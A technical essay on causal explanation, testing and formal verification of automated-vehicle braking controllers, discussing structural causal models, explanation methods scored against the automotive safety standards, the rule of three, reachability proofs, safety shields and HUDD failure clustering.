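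Guo and colleagues, who work at the carmaker Geely, also examined SparseDrive, a publicly available planner, on 81 frames of real driving. Objects that could affect the car had on average 9.5 times as much influence on the plan as objects that could not. But the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the plan about as much as an average relevant one. They take this as evidence that the planner occasionally relies heavily on false causes, but comparing the largest of about 40 values with an average may exaggerate the problem. Removing the flagged objects changed the average error of the planned path only from 0.89 to 0.96 m, so an engineer who checked path error alone would hardly notice the dependence.

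### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question. Association concerns what tends to occur together, intervention concerns what happens when someone deliberately changes something, and counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

With a structural causal model, one can calculate answers at all three levels. The model consists of a graph, with arrows from causes to effects, and an equation for each variable that gives its value from its direct causes and any outside influences. To represent an intervention, which Pearl writes as do(...), one deletes the arrows into the changed variable and fixes its value.

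For the human driver in the lamp example, let H be 1 when there is a hazard, B be 1 when the driver brakes, and L be 1 when the lamp is lit. The equations are B = H and L = B. If hazards are present 3% of the time, then

P(B = 1 | L = 1) = 1

P(B = 1 | do(L = 1)) = P(B = 1) = 0.03

The driver is braking whenever the lamp is lit, but wiring the lamp to stay on would not make the driver brake more often. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) draws the same contrast and proposes that future research look at having imitators learn the probability under intervention. The network that copies the lamp follows a different equation, B = L. It brakes every time the lamp is switched on, even on an empty road, so a single experiment reveals the fault.

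Now suppose that the driver braked and the lamp lit up. Would the driver have braked if the bulb had been broken? The braking implies that there was a hazard, so H = 1. Setting L to 0 and recalculating the braking from the hazard gives B = H = 1, so the driver would have braked anyway. The network's equation gives B = L = 0, so the network would not have braked.

Association can also mislead when two conditions share a cause. Suppose a detector registers stationary vehicles too late in 10% of approaches when the camera lens is dirty and in 2% when it is clean, regardless of the sun. In winter the sun is low and road salt dirties the lens, so the lens is dirty in 80% of drives with low sun but in only 20% of the others. Late detection then occurs in 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4% of approaches with low sun and 3.6% of the rest. A manufacturer that relied on these figures might fit a sunshade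 when the car needs a lens washer. The effect of an intervention on the sun, X, comes from averaging over the states c of the lens as often as they occur overall:

P(late | do(X)) = Σ P(late | X, c) P(c)

If half of all drives have low sun, the lens is dirty half the time. The formula then gives 6% for both low and high sun, so the sun has no effect. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of correction into the training of a driving model by averaging over typical driving contexts. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) instead describes a network that processes the scene separately from the car's own motion, which makes it harder for the planner to rely on speed alone.

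The formula gives the right answer only if the graph is right, and recordings alone often cannot establish the graph. De Haan and colleagues tested a standard approach, which the PC algorithm uses, on a simulated car that has to climb a hill. The approach assumes that a real cause of the expert's action still carries information about the action once the previous state and action are known. But in a predictable system the past already determines the present, so even a real cause adds little. The two real causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the action, but only 0.013 and 0.019 bits after allowing for the past. The false cause fell from 0.654 to 0.027 bits, which made it look the most causal of the three.

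The paper's own method looks for the real causes by experiment. It trains one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, lets it act with different subsets, and keeps the inputs that lead to good results. In the simplest tasks, it found the real causes within tens of trials. The paper does not test the method on driving, where letting a car act on the wrong inputs is acceptable only in a simulator.

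Editing the camera images is a safer experiment, but it can leave traces of the cause in the model's other inputs. Manalu and colleagues remove an object from the images and run the model again without changing the record of the car's motion. If the car had already begun to slow for that object, the slowing is still in the record, and the model may keep slowing the car as a result. A structural causal model of the scene would include an arrow from the object to the car's earlier speed, so the engineer would know to change the speed record too.

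Some developers also train driving models to write counterfactual reasoning before making a decision. Oh and Lee (2026) argue in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* that much of what earlier work calls counterfactual only considers how the action might change now, which is a question of intervention. They trained five models on accident videos to write true counterfactuals about the cause of the accident, and compared them with versions trained without this step. The models changed their decisions about as often when an irrelevant object was masked as when the object that caused the accident was masked, whereas people changed theirs only when the cause was hidden.

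After the training, correct decisions to stop rose from 21.7% to 45.7% in one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but correct decisions to keep going fell from 59.3% to 45.1%. The model had become more cautious without becoming better at identifying causes, and a lower braking threshold would have much the same effect.

### Scoring explanation methods against the standards

Priyadershi and colleagues use Pearl's levels to decide which explanation methods can supply the evidence that safety standards call for. From ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and the AMLAS guidance, they derive 19 criteria spread over seven stages of a product's life. The four criteria for identifying hazards, for example, require that an explanation

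- contain a directed path from an input condition to hazardous behaviour,
- state the size of the effect,
- separate the effect from those of other conditions that occur with it,
- list the triggering conditions.

For each criterion, they ask whether a method's type of output could in principle satisfy it, regardless of how well someone applies the method. SHAP fails the requirement for a directed path because it produces a ranked list of inputs, with no arrows between them. A counterfactual explanation partly satisfies it, since it implies one path at a time. A structural causal model satisfies it by definition. They score six methods, including causal tracing, which they class with structural causal models as a causal method. A method earns 2 points for each criterion it satisfies, 1 for each it partly satisfies and 0 for each it fails, and the last column gives its total.

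| Method | Satisfied | Partly satisfied | Failed | Points out of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 | 35 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 | 25 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| Reasoning trace | 3 | 9 | 7 | 15 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 | 7 |

At each stage, they subtract the score of the best non-causal method from that of the best causal one and divide by the maximum possible score. They consider a causal method necessary if this gap is at least 30%. For hazard identification, a structural causal model scores 8 out of 8 and the best non-causal method, counterfactual explanation, scores 3, so the gap is (8 − 3)/8 = 62.5%. The gap is 50% for both data management and incident investigation. In the other four stages (safety requirements, model development, verification and monitoring on the road), a non-causal method does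 at least as well as the best causal one.

Changing any one score by one step leaves all three gaps above 30%. This checks the scores but not the criteria, which matter more. Priyadershi and colleagues wrote the criteria and did the scoring themselves. They plan to have two or three outside raters repeat the scoring without seeing the original scores, and have committed to downgrading any verdict the raters contest.

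The finding that structural causal models score best also depends heavily on their reading of "cause and effect" in the standards as Pearl's intervention. For hazard identification, they acknowledge that two of the four criteria formalise what the clauses imply rather than follow the wording directly. The requirement to separate an effect from other conditions is generalised from a table in which ISO/PAS 8800 lists causal Bayesian networks as one available technique. Criteria derived this way describe something close to a structural causal model, so the finding is hardly surprising.

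Engineers often use "cause and effect" more loosely, to mean a well-reasoned account of how one event led to another. The NTSB's account of why the car in Philadelphia did not brake is a directed chain in this sense, which investigators worked out from recorded data and knowledge of the design without fitting a causal model. The comparison of six explanation methods leaves out this kind of ordinary engineering analysis.

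Classifying SHAP as purely associational is also too strict in one respect, because SHAP replaces inputs and runs the model again, which is an intervention on the model. For the network that copies the lamp, it correctly identifies the lamp as what makes the network brake. SHAP cannot show how conditions outside the network produce its inputs, for instance that road salt and not the sun is spoiling the image, and a hazard analysis needs that causal link as well.

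### What happened when the methods were applied

Priyadershi and colleagues applied three of the methods to an NVIDIA driving model and the 1,996 clips that also appear in *Lost in Fog*. They disturbed the images at several strengths in seven ways: brightening, darkening, random noise, fog, motion blur, rain and blocking part of the view. With the clean versions, this gave 79,840 results. Since the researchers had added the disturbances themselves, they knew the right answer in every case.

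In silent failures, the model's written reason stayed the same although the end of its planned path moved by more than a metre. For these failures, SHAP ranked the active disturbance among the top five inputs in 52.9% of the matched cases. A random ordering of ten inputs would do so 50% of the time, so how good this result is depends on how many inputs were ranked. In one case, the model was approaching a stop signal at low speed with brightened images and its planned path shifted severely, but SHAP ranked the brightening eighth.

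The structural causal model did worse than its score of 35 points might suggest. The researchers used two algorithms, one of them PC, to learn the graph from the results. At the main significance threshold of 0.01, the graph contained a causal path to the shifted plan from only three of the seven disturbances: brightening, darkening and noise. A looser threshold of 0.05 added fog. Motion blur, rain and blocked views were still missing at 0.10, although all three did shift the plan. Priyadershi and colleagues attribute this to the statistical test, which has difficulty detecting small effects in data columns that are mostly zeros. A manufacturer that relied on this graph would omit these three conditions from its hazard analysis.

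In contrast, a simple comparison of the clean and disturbed clips found all seven effects. This comparison is an intervention in Pearl's sense and answers the causal question directly, because Priyadershi and colleagues deliberately added the disturbances to the same clips. They nevertheless describe it as correlational and suggest it for preliminary screening. The result supports their demand for causal evidence but weakens the case for obtaining it from a learned graph. An experiment is more reliable than a learned graph when engineers can change the input and run the model again, so they need a causal model mainly when they cannot repeat the event, as after a crash.

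The pilot gave its worst result in incident investigation. The researchers tried to identify the active disturbance from its effects further along in the system, as an investigator would have to. They were right in 30.4% of cases, while always naming the most common disturbance would have been right in 30.8%. In the brightened approach to the stop signal, the causal model identified one of the problem's consequences as its source. The scoring requires a causal method for incident investigation and two other stages, but a method can produce the required type of evidence and still name the wrong cause.

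### Explaining a missed braking event

An explanation of a failure can be correct but unsuited to its purpose. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between reproducing a failure and avoiding it. A sufficient explanation is a smallest set of conditions that reproduces the failure when all other conditions are absent. A necessary explanation is a smallest set of conditions whose removal prevents the failure when all other conditions remain.

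Suppose the car in the running example failed to brake for the stationary vehicle. The sun was low, the lens was dirty and the vehicle was white. Engineers replay the approach in a simulator with different combinations of these conditions and get these results:

| Low sun | Dirty lens | White vehicle | Does the car brake in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | no |
| yes | yes | no | no |
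| yes | no | yes | no |
| yes | no | no | yes |
| no | yes or no | yes or no | yes |

Low sun and a dirty lens together form a sufficient explanation, and so do low sun and a white vehicle. An engineer who found only the first might fit a lens washer, but the car would still miss white vehicles in low sun. The necessary explanations are low sun by itself, or the dirty lens and the white vehicle together, so the design has to cope with either low sun or both of the other conditions.

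Testers can use the sufficient explanations to find more failures of the same kind, by keeping low sun and a dirty lens fixed while varying the road and traffic. Designers can use the necessary ones to see which change would have prevented the failure. Yaacov and colleagues also measure each condition's responsibility, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it. Low sun has a responsibility of 1, and the other two conditions have ½ each. SHAP would also give each condition a single number, but those numbers would not show that cleaning the lens prevents the failure only if the white vehicle is also absent.

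Both kinds of explanation depend on how the investigator defines the failure. If the NTSB's account of the Philadelphia crash is right, accepting the radar signal alone would have triggered emergency braking, so the rule against braking on radar alone is a necessary explanation of why the car did not brake. The rule is not a necessary explanation of the collision, because the sensors registered the stationary car too late for braking to prevent it. The moving car would have had to detect the stationary one earlier or travel more slowly to avoid hitting it.

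Finding these explanations takes many simulated runs, because 19 conditions have 524,288 combinations. Yaacov and colleagues tested a faster search on 1,500 simulated crashes in which a learned controller had to steer around 15 to 19 obstacles. Their method estimates each obstacle's responsibility from random removals, then removes the most responsible ones first. It averaged 52 to 2,305 runs, depending on the track and the number of obstacles, while a search through all sets in order of size averaged 159 to 3,169. They did not let the method remove the obstacle the car had hit, since that prevents the crash without explaining it. For the same reason, an investigator of a missed braking event would leave the stationary vehicle in place.

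These definitions assume that each condition can change without affecting the others. That assumption holds for obstacles on a simulated track, but on a real road, a lower sun also lengthens shadows and changes contrast. The method also needs a simulator that reproduces the real failure and a controller that behaves the same way each time under the same conditions. For a model that uses random numbers to plan its path, an engineer would have to repeat every combination of conditions many times and compare how often the car fails.

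## Whether the vehicle brakes safely in every situation

An explanation of a braking decision covers only one moment, so it can't support a safety case on its own, which has to cover all the operating conditions. Even if engineers have faithful explanations of a hundred braking decisions, all made for the right reasons, the car can still crash in the next situation it meets.

### Two controllers with the same explanation

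So far, the formula v²/(2d) has been used in place of a trained model. A second controller could give the same output, except that it releases the brake whenever the gap is between 8 and 12 m. SHAP explains the decision at 20 m and 16 m/s by running a controller only at gaps of 20 and 50 m. Both controllers give the same output at those gaps, so their SHAP values are the same.

Other methods also fail to reveal the difference. Integrated gradients varies the gap from 50 to 20 m, so it never evaluates the controllers at shorter gaps. If emergency braking starts at a demand of 5 m/s², a counterfactual search finds that neither controller would have braked at 25.6 m, a change of 5.6 m. The second controller would not have braked at 12 m either, but a search that returns only the smallest change leaves this out because it is a change of 8 m. All these explanations are faithful, since they correctly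 describe the decision at 20 m, which both controllers make for the right reasons.

On the road, both cars start braking at 8.4 m/s² after the 0.3 s delay, 15.2 m from the stationary vehicle. At 12 m, both have slowed to 14.2 m/s. The first car keeps braking and stops just as it reaches the vehicle. The second coasts from 12 m to 8 m, where it would need to brake at 12.6 m/s² to stop in time. Even if its brakes release and reapply instantly, and then deliver 9.8 m/s², it hits the vehicle at 6.7 m/s (24 km/h).

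One could reply that the engineers should have explained more decisions. The table shows the SHAP values at a gap of 10 m, with the same baseline of 50 m and 10 m/s.

| Decision explained | Controller | Demand (m/s²) | Share of the gap | Share of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m, 16 m/s | first | 6.4 | 2.67 | 2.73 |
| 20 m, 16 m/s | second | 6.4 | 2.67 | 2.73 |
| 10 m, 16 m/s | first | 12.8 | 7.12 | 4.68 |
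| 10 m, 16 m/s | second | 0 | −1.78 | 0.78 |

The braking demand of zero in the last row is enough to reveal the fault. Any engineer would also see that something is wrong from the explanation in that row, where a short gap reduces the demand. But SHAP ran the controller four times to produce the row, and only one of those runs was the ordinary output at 10 m. The engineers could have used the other three to test three more situations. The choice of situation exposed the fault, and engineers can choose situations without explaining the controller's output.

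Explanations are more useful when a fault also affects correct decisions. A network that brakes for the stripes of a pedestrian crossing relies on the stripes even when a pedestrian is there, so explaining a correct decision can reveal the fault. By contrast, explaining a decision outside the range of 8 to 12 m would not reveal the second controller's fault.

With two inputs, engineers would soon try a gap in that range. With more inputs, a fault can affect only a tiny fraction of possible situations. A fault that occurs only when each of seven inputs is within a particular tenth of its range affects one situation in ten million, so a million randomly chosen decisions would have only about a 10% chance of including it, even if engineers explained every one. Explaining decisions as the car drives and raising an alarm when an explanation looks odd would not help, because the controller would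 already have released the brake.

### The same controller on a different road

Even with the first controller, which has no such fault, the car can crash if the road changes. The table again uses the running example, in which the car approaches the vehicle at 16 m/s from 20 m away and, after 0.3 s, brakes as hard as the road allows.

| Road | Available deceleration | Result | Gap needed to stop, including the delay |
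|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, level | 8.8 m/s² | stops 0.7 m short | 19.3 m |
| Dry, 5% downhill | 8.3 m/s² | impact at 1.8 m/s | 20.2 m |
| Wet, level | 4.9 m/s² | impact at 10.3 m/s | 30.9 m |
| Packed snow, level | 1.5 m/s² | impact at 14.5 m/s | 90.1 m |

The controller receives only the gap and the speed, so its first output and the explanation of that output are the same on all four roads. On the wet road, the car hits the vehicle at about two thirds of its original speed, even though the controller worked as designed.

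Engineers could give the model a grip estimate as another input, and an explanation could show whether the model used it. They would still have to measure how accurate the estimate is and how quickly it changes when the car drives from a dry road onto a wet one.

### What failure-free tests support

A single drive on a test track would reveal the second controller's fault. A car approaching a stationary vehicle passes through every gap on the way, including those between 8 and 12 m, so the test covers situations nobody had to think of in advance. It also includes the brakes, the tyres and the delay. But a test covers only the road and weather on the day, and the number of tests limits how low a failure rate they can support.

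That limit follows from a short calculation. Suppose the function fails in a proportion p of the situations in which it has to brake, which engineers call demands. If the demands are independent of one another, the probability of n demands in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

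For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, a manufacturer that records 30,000 demands without a failure can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. If the true rate were any higher, 30,000 successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. A single failure raises the number of demands needed for the same claim to about 47,000.

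Chae and colleagues' controller hit no crossing pedestrian in 10,000 simulated trials at a time to collision of 1.5 s. By this rule, that result supports a failure rate below 3 in 10,000 for that simulator setting. SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, but even if those had been a random sample of real demands, they would support only a failure rate below about 11%.

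The tested demands also have to be representative of real ones, which is usually the hardest condition to meet. If 1% of real demands involve low sun on a wet road and the tests include none, the function could fail every time those conditions occur, which is 1 in 100 real demands, and still pass all 30,000 tests. Repeating one test 30,000 times does not help, because the results are not independent. Strictly, the manufacturer also has to restart the count whenever it retrains the model, unless it can show that the change does not matter.

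Emergencies are rare, so driving on public roads is a slow way to collect them. If, for illustration, a car needed emergency braking once every 50,000 km, collecting 30,000 emergencies would take 1.5 billion km. Needless braking happens outside emergencies, so it must be measured separately, by distance driven. To support a claim that it happens less than once per 100,000 km, the cars must cover 300,000 km without any needless braking.

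Manufacturers therefore rely heavily on simulation, which generates braking demands quickly but adds the assumption that the simulator resembles the road. Applying the rule of three to simulated runs does not test that assumption, however many runs there are.

### Proofs about learned braking and following

Formal verification checks whole ranges of situations at once. Reachability analysis, a common form, starts from a set of states, such as every gap from 59 to 62 m combined with every speed from 30 to 30.5 m/s. The software calculates a set containing every state the car could be in one control step later, then repeats this for each following step. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states, the car cannot reach an unsafe state from any state in the starting set. Exact sets take too long to compute, so the calculated sets are usually somewhat too large. A "safe" result is still valid,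 but an overlap may be a false alarm.

*NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) applies this to a network for adaptive cruise control. The network has five layers of 20 neurons and issues a command every 0.1 s. The car starts at 30 to 30.5 m/s, about 60 m behind another car, which suddenly brakes at 5 m/s². The network has to maintain a gap of at least 10 m plus the distance the car would travel in 1.4 s at its current speed, or 52 m at 30 m/s. The analysis covers five seconds.

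Tran and colleagues first used a simple linear model of how the cars move. With it, the network was safe if the car in front started at 27 m/s or more, and unsafe at the lower speeds they tried, from 24 to 27 m/s. "Unsafe" here means that the gap fell below the required distance, not necessarily that the cars collided. When they added a small friction term, the network was unsafe at every speed. The term lowers a car's acceleration by less than 0.05 m/s² at 30 m/s, so after a tiny change to the assumptions, the safety proof no longer held. The researchers attribute this to the network being trained only on the linear model. The second analysis also used continuous time instead of steps of 0.1 s, so friction may not be the whole reason.

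That network received the distance as a number. Proving that a network is safe is much harder when it receives camera images, because nobody can write down the set of all images that show a vehicle 20 m ahead. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, avoid this difficulty by replacing the camera with a second network that generates images. The inputs to this second network are the distance to the obstacle and four other numbers, which represent everything else that can vary in the scene. Existing software can then analyse the generator and the braking controller together as one large network with only a few inputs.

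Their test case closely resembles the running example, with a car approaching a stopped vehicle. They divided all gaps up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into a grid of 10,000 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s, and tried to determine which starting cells would always let the car stop in time. With the controller acting 20 times a second, simulations found collisions starting from 3,463 cells. The analysis proved 2,669 cells safe and left 3,868 undecided.

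If full braking gives 9.8 m/s², no controller could stop the car in time from about a quarter of the grid, so some of the unsafe cells are not the controller's fault. Most of the undecided cells result from the analysis, which rounds the car's possible states up to whole cells. A car moving at 0.3 m/s covers only 1.5 cm in one control step, but if it crosses the edge of a cell, the analysis has to assume it could be anywhere in the next one. In the analysis, rounding at every step moves even a nearly stationary car all the way to the obstacle. When Cai and colleagues rounded after every step, they could not prove any cell safe. Rounding after every third step let them prove the 2,669 cells safe.

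Rounding also happens less often if the controller makes decisions less often. At five decisions a second, the undecided share of the grid fell from 38.7% to 3.5%, but the number of unsafe cells rose by 4.4%. A manufacturer would therefore have to weigh easier verification against slightly worse braking.

The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it excludes low sun on a wet road if the generator cannot produce that scene. Cai and colleagues say that a safe result does not guarantee safety in the real world. Their equations also apply the commanded deceleration without delay and do not include the condition of the road.

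#### Safety without a time limit

A proof that covers only five seconds of driving is of limited use for an hour-long trip. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, remove the time limit by first proving a rule about safe driving and then checking that the network follows it. They use differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion, such as a car that keeps moving between braking commands.

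The rule builds on the same stopping distance as the running example. Let p be the gap, w the speed at which it closes and B the deceleration of full braking. The car is in a safe state if it still has room to stop:

p ≥ w²/(2B)

It may coast until its next decision, at most T seconds later, only if it will have room to stop afterwards:

p − wT > w²/(2B)

At 16 m/s, with B = 9.8 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, this allows coasting at any gap above 14.7 m. A similar condition limits acceleration, and full braking is always allowed. If the car starts in a safe state and every permitted action leads to another safe state, it stays safe however long the trip lasts. The remaining task is to prove that the network never outputs a forbidden action in a safe state. This concerns only the network, so the software can check it without simulating the drive.

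Teuber and colleagues checked two networks that follow a car driving at constant speed. In the larger one, about 3% of the inputs led to forbidden actions. One cluster of these inputs lay near a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 25, and a simulated car that passed through it crashed. This network is a real counterpart to the second controller, since it mostly drives well but behaves dangerously in some states. The software listed all of these states, and the researchers retrained the network with more practice in them. After two rounds of retraining, they could prove it safe except at gaps below 0.08, which they propose to leave to a separate emergency braking function.

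The analyses took between 47 and 300 seconds, but they used a value of 100 for full braking. In metres per second squared, that is about ten times what tyres can deliver. A real car cannot stop from 25 m/s in 5 m, so the pocket would not count as a safe state for one. The study shows that the method works on a network of this size, but a manufacturer would have to repeat the proof with realistic brakes.

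*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) extends the method to a car in front that can brake at any moment. It also lets the following car's braking strength vary, so the rule has to assume the weakest braking for the following car and the strongest for the car in front. If both travel at 16 m/s, and the weakest braking is 6 m/s² and the strongest 9.8 m/s², the following car stops in 21.3 m and the car in front in 13.1 m. The following car therefore needs a gap of at least 8.2 m, plus the distance it covers before its next decision.

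The researchers trained a network in traffic with frequent emergency braking by other cars, then ran 1,000 simulations in which the car in front braked hard. None ended in a crash, which by the rule of three supports a crash rate below 0.3%. Verification took 1.9 hours and found 11,059 regions of inputs in which the network broke the safety rule. Simulations started from those regions produced 8,713 crashes with a hard-braking car in front and 4,852 with ordinary simulated traffic. The original 1,000 runs produced no crashes because their randomly chosen starting states rarely fell in those regions. An engineer who looked only at those runs, or at explanations of decisions taken from them, would have seen no sign of the problem.

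The proofs also exposed differences between the written specification and the simulator supplied with the task. In the specification, the brake command always slows a moving car, but in the simulator's default settings it lowers a target speed by 5 m/s. A car moving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would therefore respond to the brake command by speeding up to 15 m/s. A proof based on the specification would not apply to that car, so Prebet and colleagues had to change the setting before they could use their result.

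The simulator also produced some false crashes. In 221 of the simulations that started from the listed regions, the car crashed even when it braked at full force throughout, which the proof had ruled out. The simulator had calculated the motion in steps that were too coarse. With finer steps, the crashes under full braking disappeared, but in almost all of these cases the crash caused by the network's own decision remained.

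Formal verification covers every state in a specified set, which neither tests nor explanations can do, but its results apply only to the equations used to model the car. Engineers need track tests to establish that those equations describe the actual car.

### What a verified explanation guarantees

Some researchers combine the two approaches by attaching a proof to an explanation. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents ViTaX, a method for networks that classify images. The user names the most dangerous mistake, such as reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h speed limit. ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the score for the dangerous class. It then searches for the longest list of top-ranked pixels that can all change by a set amount, ε, without the dangerous class outscoring the correct one.

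The search halves the range of possible lengths at each step, and verification software checks each candidate list. The result is a statement of the form "even if these pixels change by up to ε, the score for 'stop' stays above the score for '60 km/h'". Philosophers call this a semifactual. Unlike a counterfactual, it describes changes that would not alter the decision.

For a braking detector, the user might choose "empty road" as the dangerous alternative to "stationary vehicle". The guarantee would then cover every combination of small changes to the listed pixels, which sampling could not do. It would still apply to only one image, not the next camera frame, and would not cover larger changes or changes to any other pixel.

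In their experiments, Wang and colleagues required only that the correct class score higher than one named alternative, so a third class could still score higher than both. A detector guaranteed not to change its answer to "empty road" might still change it to "overhead sign", and the car would not brake.

The researchers tested ViTaX on handwritten digits, letters, traffic signs and a network that guides a taxiing aircraft, but not on braking. For traffic signs, the average list contained about 31 input values and took 47 seconds to compute. When the researchers kept the listed values fixed and replaced the rest of the image with material from the dangerous class, the network switched to that class in 30% of trials, so the rest of the image also affects the classification.

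A similar guarantee for the second controller would show that its demand stays above 3 m/s² when the gap is within 5 m of 20 m. This would be correct, since the demand at 25 m is 5.1 m/s², but the guarantee would only cover gaps down to 15 m, and the fault begins at 12 m. Extending the range to 8 m or more either side of 20 m would make the proof fail and reveal the fault. The size of the range therefore matters more than whether the explanation comes with a proof.

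### Controllers and monitors that people can read

All these difficulties arise because the explanation is separate from the controller. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends models that people can read directly, which need no separate explanation. She argues that an explanation agreeing with a model in every case would be equivalent to the model and could replace it, while a simpler one must be wrong in some cases. She also argues that directly readable models are often just as accurate when the inputs are few and meaningful.

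Gap and speed are inputs of that kind. If the second controller were written as rules, it would contain a line such as "if the gap is between 8 and 12 m, release the brake", and a reviewer could find it without running the controller. Such rules are hard to write for camera pixels, so Rudin's argument applies much better to the braking decision than to the detection before it.

Some models fall between the two. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each trained on a different sample of the data, and a braking controller could use the average of their outputs as its demand. A person can read one tree but can't average a hundred by eye. A computer can, because every tree only compares inputs with fixed numbers. Suppose the forest has 100 trees with 49 comparisons each, and half of the comparisons are about the gap and half about the speed. These divide the possible situations into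 at most about 6 million rectangles, and the demand is constant within each one. A program can check them all quickly and would certainly find a release of the brake between 8 and 12 m. With seven inputs, the same number of comparisons could create more than 10¹⁹ regions, which is too many to check one by one.

A manufacturer that wants to keep a neural network can instead put the readable logic in a safety monitor, a separate component that blocks or overrides unsafe commands. The rule of Teuber and colleagues can serve as one, because it specifies which commands are safe in each state. Prebet and colleagues tried this on an earlier network, which had learned in traffic where other cars seldom braked hard. When the car in front did brake hard, and the network's own car had only the weakest braking in the specification, it crashed in 99.6% of 1,000 runs. They tested one monitor that replaced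 any forbidden command with braking, and another, usually called a shield, that chose the permitted command the network ranked highest. Both reduced the crashes to zero without requiring anyone to understand why the network had selected commands that kept the car driving.

A monitor makes part of the safety argument independent of the network, but people then have to understand the monitor. Developers often store a shield as a table that lists the permitted actions for every state, and such tables can be as hard to read as a network. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) convert the table into decision trees.

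The method starts from a world model, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. From this it calculates the lowest achievable risk of breaking the safety rule after each action. A state is safe if every action has an acceptable risk, critical if only some do, and dangerous if none does but the rule has not yet been broken. One tree sorts states into these three categories and a fourth for states in which the rule is already broken. A second tree shows which actions the monitor permits in a given part of the first. If the user asks why an action is forbidden, a third diagram shows what could happen after it.

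In one illustration, the obstacle is 4 m ahead, and the monitor permits only braking. The first tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 m. The second tree shows that the car could have kept its speed if the distance had been more than 5 m. The third diagram shows that keeping the speed now would halve the distance, and even braking after that would end in a collision within two steps.

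The largest test was a simulated three-lane motorway, where the monitor's table had 232,216 entries. A single tree with the same content had 555 nodes. Splitting it gave a first tree of 57 nodes and second trees averaging about 45. Unlike a surrogate tree fitted to a network's behaviour, these trees match the table exactly, so they show the monitor's actual rules. Rieder and colleagues judge how easy the trees are to understand by counting nodes and have not yet tested them with users. A tree of 57 nodes is far too large for most people to take in at a glance.

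The trees are also limited by the world model. In the motorway example, the monitor has to keep a distance of 20 m, and the car's speed always stays between 20 and 29 m/s, so the car cannot stop. The monitor therefore could not protect it from the stationary vehicle in the running example unless there was a free lane beside it. A reader can work this out from the stated limits, which is an advantage over a neural network. But somebody has to build another model before the monitor can be used for emergency braking.

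Even a correct and readable monitor depends on its sensor data. Suppose the monitor lets a car at 16 m/s coast until the gap is 14.7 m, and the detection software overestimates the gap by 5 m. The monitor then intervenes at a true gap of 9.7 m, and the car hits the stationary vehicle at 8.1 m/s even with immediate full braking. If the software mistakes a shadow for a vehicle, the monitor makes the car brake unnecessarily, even though the tree accurately shows why the car braked. In the Philadelphia crash, a monitor that relied on the fused sensors would have received their data too late to prevent the collision.

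## Finding braking faults with explanations

An explanation can help engineers find a fault even if it is incomplete or sometimes wrong, because they can test whatever it suggests. Suppose a car brakes unnecessarily near bridges, and saliency maps of the camera images highlight the shadow on the road. The engineers can brighten the shadow in those images and run the model again. If the braking demand disappears, the experiment has established the fault, whether or not the maps are reliable. A wrong suggestion would take them about an afternoon to rule out.

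The maps are only worth having if they help engineers find faults that ordinary error analysis would miss or find later. In that analysis, engineers group failures by recorded conditions, such as weather, distance and time of day, and compare the error rates. This requires no knowledge of the model's internals, but it cannot show that failures depend on a condition nobody recorded.

### Sorting a detector's failures by cause

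A detector tested on a hundred thousand images may fail on several thousand, which is too many for a person to study one by one. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) presents HUDD, a method for sorting these images. It assumes that images on which the detector fails for the same reason have similar saliency maps, even if the images look different.

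HUDD uses maps of the network's internal layers, which give each neuron a share of the output. The technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the output score and works backwards. Each neuron passes its share to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. For neuron i in one layer and the neurons l in the next, the share is

Rᵢ = Σₗ ( aᵢwᵢₗ / Σₘ aₘwₘₗ ) Rₗ

where a is a neuron's activation and w is the weight of a connection, counting only positive weights. If a neuron with a share of 8 received contributions of 3 and 1 from two others, those two get shares of 6 and 2.

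The method then measures how much the maps differ between each pair of failed images. It starts with each image in its own group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. It chooses the number of groups beyond which further splitting would help little. An engineer looks at a few images from each group and tries to name what they have in common.

Fahmy and colleagues tested HUDD on six networks, none of which controlled braking. Four were for driver-monitoring systems under development at the car-parts supplier IEE, and the others recognised eyeglasses and traffic signs. The network that classifies the direction of the driver's gaze failed on 5,371 of 132,630 test images. HUDD sorted these failures into 16 groups, so inspecting five images from each would mean looking at 80 images, or 1.5% of the failures. For the other networks, the proportion was between 4% and 23%.

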